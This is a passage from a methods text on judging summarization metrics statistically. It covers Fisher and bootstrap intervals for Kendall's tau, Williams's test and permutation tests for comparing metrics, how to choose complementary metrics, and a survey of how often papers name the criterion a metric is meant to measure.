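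ROUGE-1 also has the highest correlation with accuracy, but this doesn't mean it checks facts. On summaries of Reddit posts, which Stiennon and colleagues had people rate in a similar way, its tau with accuracy is 0.00, although its tau with overall quality is still 0.55. Testing on a second dataset can therefore reveal a fragile correlation that isn't visible in a single table, however well labelled.

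Three further facts belong in a note below the table:

- **Other aspects held fixed.** For ROUGE-1, Ernst and colleagues found that the summary-level correlation with coherence nearly disappears when relevance is held fixed.
- **Damage to one aspect.** Shuffling a summary's sentences leaves its ROUGE-1 score unchanged, as the formula implies. Krubiński and Pecina report neither this kind of test nor the previous one for COMET or COMES.
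- **Overlap between training and test data.** When Krubiński and Pecina trained COMES on the articles used for testing, its tau with consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The published figure of 0.72 comes from unseen articles, but from systems that COMES had seen.

### How wide the intervals are

The intervals in the revised table come from the Fisher transformation, which stretches the correlation scale so that errors are roughly symmetrical. For Kendall's tau and $n$ systems, the 95% interval is

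$$\tanh\left(\text{arctanh}(\tau) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.437}{n-4}}\right).$$

With 17 systems, the part after the ± is 0.36. For ROUGE-1 and coherence, arctanh(0.25) is 0.26, so the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.61 on the stretched scale, or from −0.10 to 0.55 after converting back. ROUGE-1 could therefore put anywhere from 45% to 77% of pairs in the right order. All four of ROUGE-1's intervals include a tau of 0.4, so its row gives little reason to call it a better measure of fluency than of coherence.

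Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and Deutsch and colleagues found that summarization data generally violate this assumption. They compared the formula with bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To bootstrap SummEval, a researcher draws 17 systems and 100 articles at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the correlation. The researcher repeats the draw and the calculation many times and takes the middle 95% of the correlations as the interval.

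Deutsch and colleagues tested each method by splitting the systems and articles in half, computing an interval from one half, and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They did this 1,000 times with QAEval, a metric based on answering questions. The results for SummEval at the system level, using Pearson's coefficient, were:

| Method for a 95% interval | How often it contained the other half's correlation |
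|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 87% |
| Resampling articles only | 70% |
| Resampling systems only | 81% |
| Resampling both | 98% |

Resampling only the articles treats the systems as fixed, which is appropriate for a claim about those 17 systems but not for one about new systems. Resampling both articles and systems produced the interval mentioned earlier for ROUGE-2 and relevance, −0.09 to 0.84, which is wider than any in the revised table. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that ROUGE-2 could be misordering between 9% and 54% of pairs. Other researchers can compute such an interval only if a paper releases the scores of individual summaries.

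A small "±" beside a correlation may reflect only the variation between trained versions of a metric, not the uncertainty from comparing few systems. Krubiński and Pecina report a tau of 0.264 ± 0.04 between COMES's coherence output and the coherence ratings by Stiennon and colleagues. The 0.04 is the standard deviation over ten trained versions of COMES, all tested on the same systems. The printed correlations are consistent with a comparison of 18 systems, for which the Fisher interval is −0.08 to 0.55. A table's caption should state which of these uncertainties the table reports.

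The systems' own scores are uncertain too. Xiao and colleagues estimate the error in a system's average score as

$$\sigma_E = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the systems' scores and $\rho$ is the metric's reliability across articles. For METEOR, with rescaled scores, this gives $0.38\sqrt{1-0.966}$, or 0.07, and they advise against making much of a smaller difference between two systems. This is a lenient rule. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.10.

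### Williams's test

Two metrics can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly, because both are compared with the same human ratings. If the raters were unusually harsh on one system, that affects both correlations. Williams's test, published in 1959, takes this into account. It needs metric A's correlation with the ratings ($r_A$), metric B's ($r_B$), and the correlation between the two metrics ($r_{AB}$):

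$$t = (r_A - r_B)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \left(\frac{r_A+r_B}{2}\right)^2(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_A^2 - r_B^2 - r_{AB}^2 + 2r_A r_B r_{AB}$$

A researcher compares the result with a $t$ distribution with $n - 3$ degrees of freedom. Suppose that metrics A and B have Pearson correlations of 0.7 and 0.5 with the coherence ratings of 17 systems. There are then 14 degrees of freedom, so $t$ has to exceed 1.76 for the difference between the correlations to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

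| Correlation between the two metrics | $t$ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.17 | No |
| 0.9 | 2.58 | Yes |

If two metrics score the systems almost alike, chance tends to raise or lower their correlations with the human ratings together, so a gap of 0.2 between those correlations is harder to explain by chance. A paper should therefore report the correlations between its metrics. The test can also compare two cells in one row, such as ROUGE-1 under fluency and under coherence. Both cells then use the same metric scores, and the correlation between the two sets of human ratings replaces $r_{AB}$.

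Williams's test can easily miss real differences between summarization metrics. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with versions that used only a random share of each summary's words and so were very likely worse. On SummEval, the test almost never detected the difference, which they attribute to ROUGE-1's modest correlations with human ratings. For German-to-English translation in the 2019 WMT competition, where metrics correlated with human ratings at 0.9 on average, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found three.

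They recommend a permutation test instead. It puts both metrics' scores on the same scale, then swaps the two scores for each summary with a probability of one half. It repeats this many times and counts how often the swapped scores produce a larger gap in correlation than the original ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the repetitions, the original gap is significant. This test had the highest power in their simulation.

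Whichever test a paper uses, it has to account for the number of comparisons. With three evaluators and four aspects, there can be twelve comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which Deutsch and colleagues applied to their groups of tests, would then lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004.

### Choosing a small set of metrics

If one metric can't cover every aspect, a paper can report several that complement one another. Ridenour, Agrawal and Olabisi (2022), in *Assessing Inter-metric Correlation for Multi-document Summarization Evaluation*, argue for a small set of metrics that each reflect a different aspect and aren't redundant. To find redundant metrics, they calculated system-level correlations among 16 metrics, half of which need a reference, on five datasets of news, scientific peer reviews, tweets and chats.

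The metrics that use references mostly agreed with one another but hardly at all with the reference-free ones. Ridenour and colleagues recommend reporting some of each kind. The reference-free metrics also largely agreed among themselves when each summary covered one document, so a few of them might be enough in that case, but they agreed little when a summary covered several documents.

Low correlation between metrics is a poor basis for choosing them, however, because they can disagree when they measure different aspects or when one measures nothing well. Ridenour and colleagues suspect that the reference-free metrics disagreed on multi-document summaries because the varied source documents are hard to compare with a summary. If so, reporting more of these metrics would add noise.

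Highly correlated metrics aren't necessarily redundant either. If good systems are good at everything, as Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) suggest, an excellent fluency metric and an excellent relevance metric would correlate. A rule against correlated metrics would then discard one of them.

A perturbation test is a better basis for choosing a set of metrics. A set covers coherence if at least one of its scores falls clearly when the sentences are shuffled, and a metric is redundant if it reacts to the same kinds of damage as another. In the test by Ernst and colleagues, chrF failed for coherence and METEOR for fluency, and adding ROUGE-1 to those two would not fill the gap in coherence. *The illusion of a perfect metric* also recommends combining complementary metrics chosen for the task, but it describes a study of generated code in which Scalabrino and colleagues found no satisfactory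 combination. Researchers may have to report that they have no automatic measure of an aspect.

Documentation can help a researcher shortlist metrics. *AutoMetrics* (2025) introduces a collection of 48 metrics, each with a "Metric Card" that records its intended use and links to similar metrics. A researcher can learn from a card that a metric was designed for translation, but would need to test the metric to establish what it measures in summaries.

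### A checklist, and how often papers name the aspect

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist that addresses proxy reporting. They ask authors to tie every metric to a named criterion and check that the metric is mathematically suited to it. ROUGE, for example, shouldn't be used to support claims about logical coherence or factual consistency. For LLM judges, they ask for a comparison with human ratings on each criterion.

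These items would prevent most of the misleading cells discussed here, but the checklist doesn't include intervals, perturbation tests or correlations with the other aspects. A judge that repeated its overall rating under four aspect names could pass if that rating correlated reasonably well with the human ratings for each aspect.

Yang and colleagues also counted how often papers already name a criterion. Two annotators read 50 randomly chosen papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers mentioned metrics 183 times, and both annotators found a stated criterion for 21% of these mentions. Individually, they found one for 28% and 36%. Both judged that only 6% of the papers named a criterion for every metric. The annotators' agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.49), so the exact shares are uncertain, but even the highest is low. The papers predate the checklist,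 so these figures don't measure how well authors follow it.

The most common metrics were among the least explained. Papers named a criterion for BLEU in 12% of cases, for ROUGE in 11%, and for BERTScore and METEOR in none. For ROUGE, one paper named relevance, another named reuse of text, and a third named grammar and redundancy.

Human validation was more common for LLM judges, but of the 679 papers that used one, only 254 (37%) compared it with human ratings. In a sample of these papers, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, so a judge's good result on overall quality can't replace a test on each aspect.
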